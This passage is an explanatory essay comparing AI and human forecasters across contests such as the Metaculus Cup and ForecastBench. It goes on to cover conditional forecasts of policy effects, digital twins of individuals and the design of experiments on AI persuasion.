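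Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people had finished first and second in the previous Cup, ahead of a bot from the company Preseen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot led the summer Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people, and has since begun working with Preseen.

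Combining forecasts helps only up to a point. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Many of the extra bots were less accurate, and bots that read the same news may make the same mistakes.

### Have people already reached the limit?

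Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so a draw doesn't refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be false, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction false. If people are close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI scores should stop improving at about their current level. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether they have stopped.

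On some questions, people probably weren't close to the limit of what can be predicted. By design, about half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from share prices, economic statistics, counts of armed conflicts and similar series. In July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters in the early results for these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams simple software, which might remove much of the AI entries' advantage.

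The other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and often require judgement about something new. In April 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on these questions, against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

But contestants can see the market price, and anyone who copies it will score well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the price they were shown. None clearly beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, estimates how much information models add to the price. On average, the gain was equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome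 from 70% to 70.07%, and it was no larger in 2026 than in 2024. Superforecasters did far better by this measure in the one round with public data.

These findings weaken the claim that AI has matched human judgement on market questions, at least for ordinary models before the July results. They give less reason to think AI faces a permanent limit. A market price already combines what many traders know, so a model reading the same news may add nothing, even if better information exists.

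There is less evidence on elections, the example Narayanan and Kapoor chose. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. Much of the difference came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. The comparison included no AI system, and 16 races would be too few to show which of two good forecasters is better anyway.

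### Months and years

AI has matched human forecasters only on fairly short-range forecasts. All the questions in Metaculus's spring contest, which opened in January, had answers by the end of May. A system can appear in ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Steering a career or a national economy may require forecasts that look years ahead.

A 2022 contest on long-term risks provides a human baseline for forecasts about three years ahead. Its participants were 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the experts were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters.

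Running the same test on today's AI would take three years. Researchers can instead ask a model about past events and hide everything published later, but hiding it all is difficult. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat superforecasters on two past ForecastBench rounds, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Later information had leaked into 1.65% of its search results, and the lead was so small that even this leak could have affected the outcome.

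Greater ability may also matter less over long periods. According to AI Impacts' summary of their argument, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that detailed prediction helps with short-term goals, while long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. This is weak evidence, since voters and company boards choose leaders for many reasons besides cognitive ability.

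Forecasters have done particularly badly on progress in AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. One such miss could easily be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters are making a shared mistake.

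AI could still be useful without becoming more accurate than the best people. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A similarly accurate system that costs far less could update its forecasts every day. An adviser who can revise a plan along the way would benefit more from daily updates than from a slightly better forecast once a year.

### Forecasting what a policy would change

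To decide how to vote, people need to know what each possible winner would change, which a forecast of the election result doesn't include. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the Democrats win. Alexander points out that even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because whatever made the condition come true may also have caused the outcome.

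Suppose a weak and a strong economy are equally likely before an election. The Democrats, in opposition, win 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, a recession follows 70% of the time after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one. The chance of a recession is then about 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. Both forecasts are correct, but the election result does not affect the economy.

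Comparing only cases with the same starting economy removes this false effect. But many other things could influence both the vote and the economy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast one by one but manageable for AI. At least one company tries something similar, according to Alexander, though nobody has studied how well it works. This method would still fail if the important factor was missing from the list.

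About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters. The institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, much as MusicLab ran the same market several times.

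Real experiments also provide known answers, and in Vivalt's test the newest models forecast many of them fairly well. But researchers can rarely assign governments or wars at random. So for the largest decisions, an AI system could have an excellent record of predicting events but almost no record of predicting the effects of its advice.

### Copies of particular people

A company or campaign might try to avoid this difficulty by testing its message on "digital twins", AI agents that imitate particular people. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitated.

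Averages are easier to reproduce than individual answers, as when GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments by simulating Americans. A set of twins can be right about a group and still be nearly useless for predicting each member. If 60% of people support a policy and each twin supports it at random with a probability of 60%, the twins' overall level of support will be about right. But a twin will agree with its human only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while guessing that everyone supports the policy would be right 60% of the time.

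Twins like these could help a campaign choose a slogan for a whole country, if they also responded to slogans as people do, but they couldn't help it decide what to say to one undecided voter. Better twins might. Personal information has so far made chatbots slightly more persuasive, and the gain from better twins could be larger.

### Persuasion against a person's interests

Narayanan and Kapoor think most tests of AI persuasion are too easy to support the conclusions usually drawn from them. In some, researchers only ask people whether they believe a claim. In others, researchers ask them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The same objection applies to the newer experiments with petitions and £1 bonuses, in which nobody had to act plainly against their own interests.

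AI has beaten elite debaters and professional fundraisers at ordinary persuasion, so skilled people were not at the limit there. Its lead over the debaters, however, seems to have depended on writing more and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. In practice, an AI persuader does not have to write at human speed, so the people it addresses face its full advantage.

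The experiments so far have not tested their narrower prediction. A fair test could offer people two savings accounts, one clearly worse, and pay them according to their choice. An AI system would recommend the worse account to some participants, and experienced salespeople would recommend it to others. If the accounts differed by only a few pounds, researchers could repay everyone afterwards. However, people might guard their own savings more carefully than a few pounds from an experimenter.
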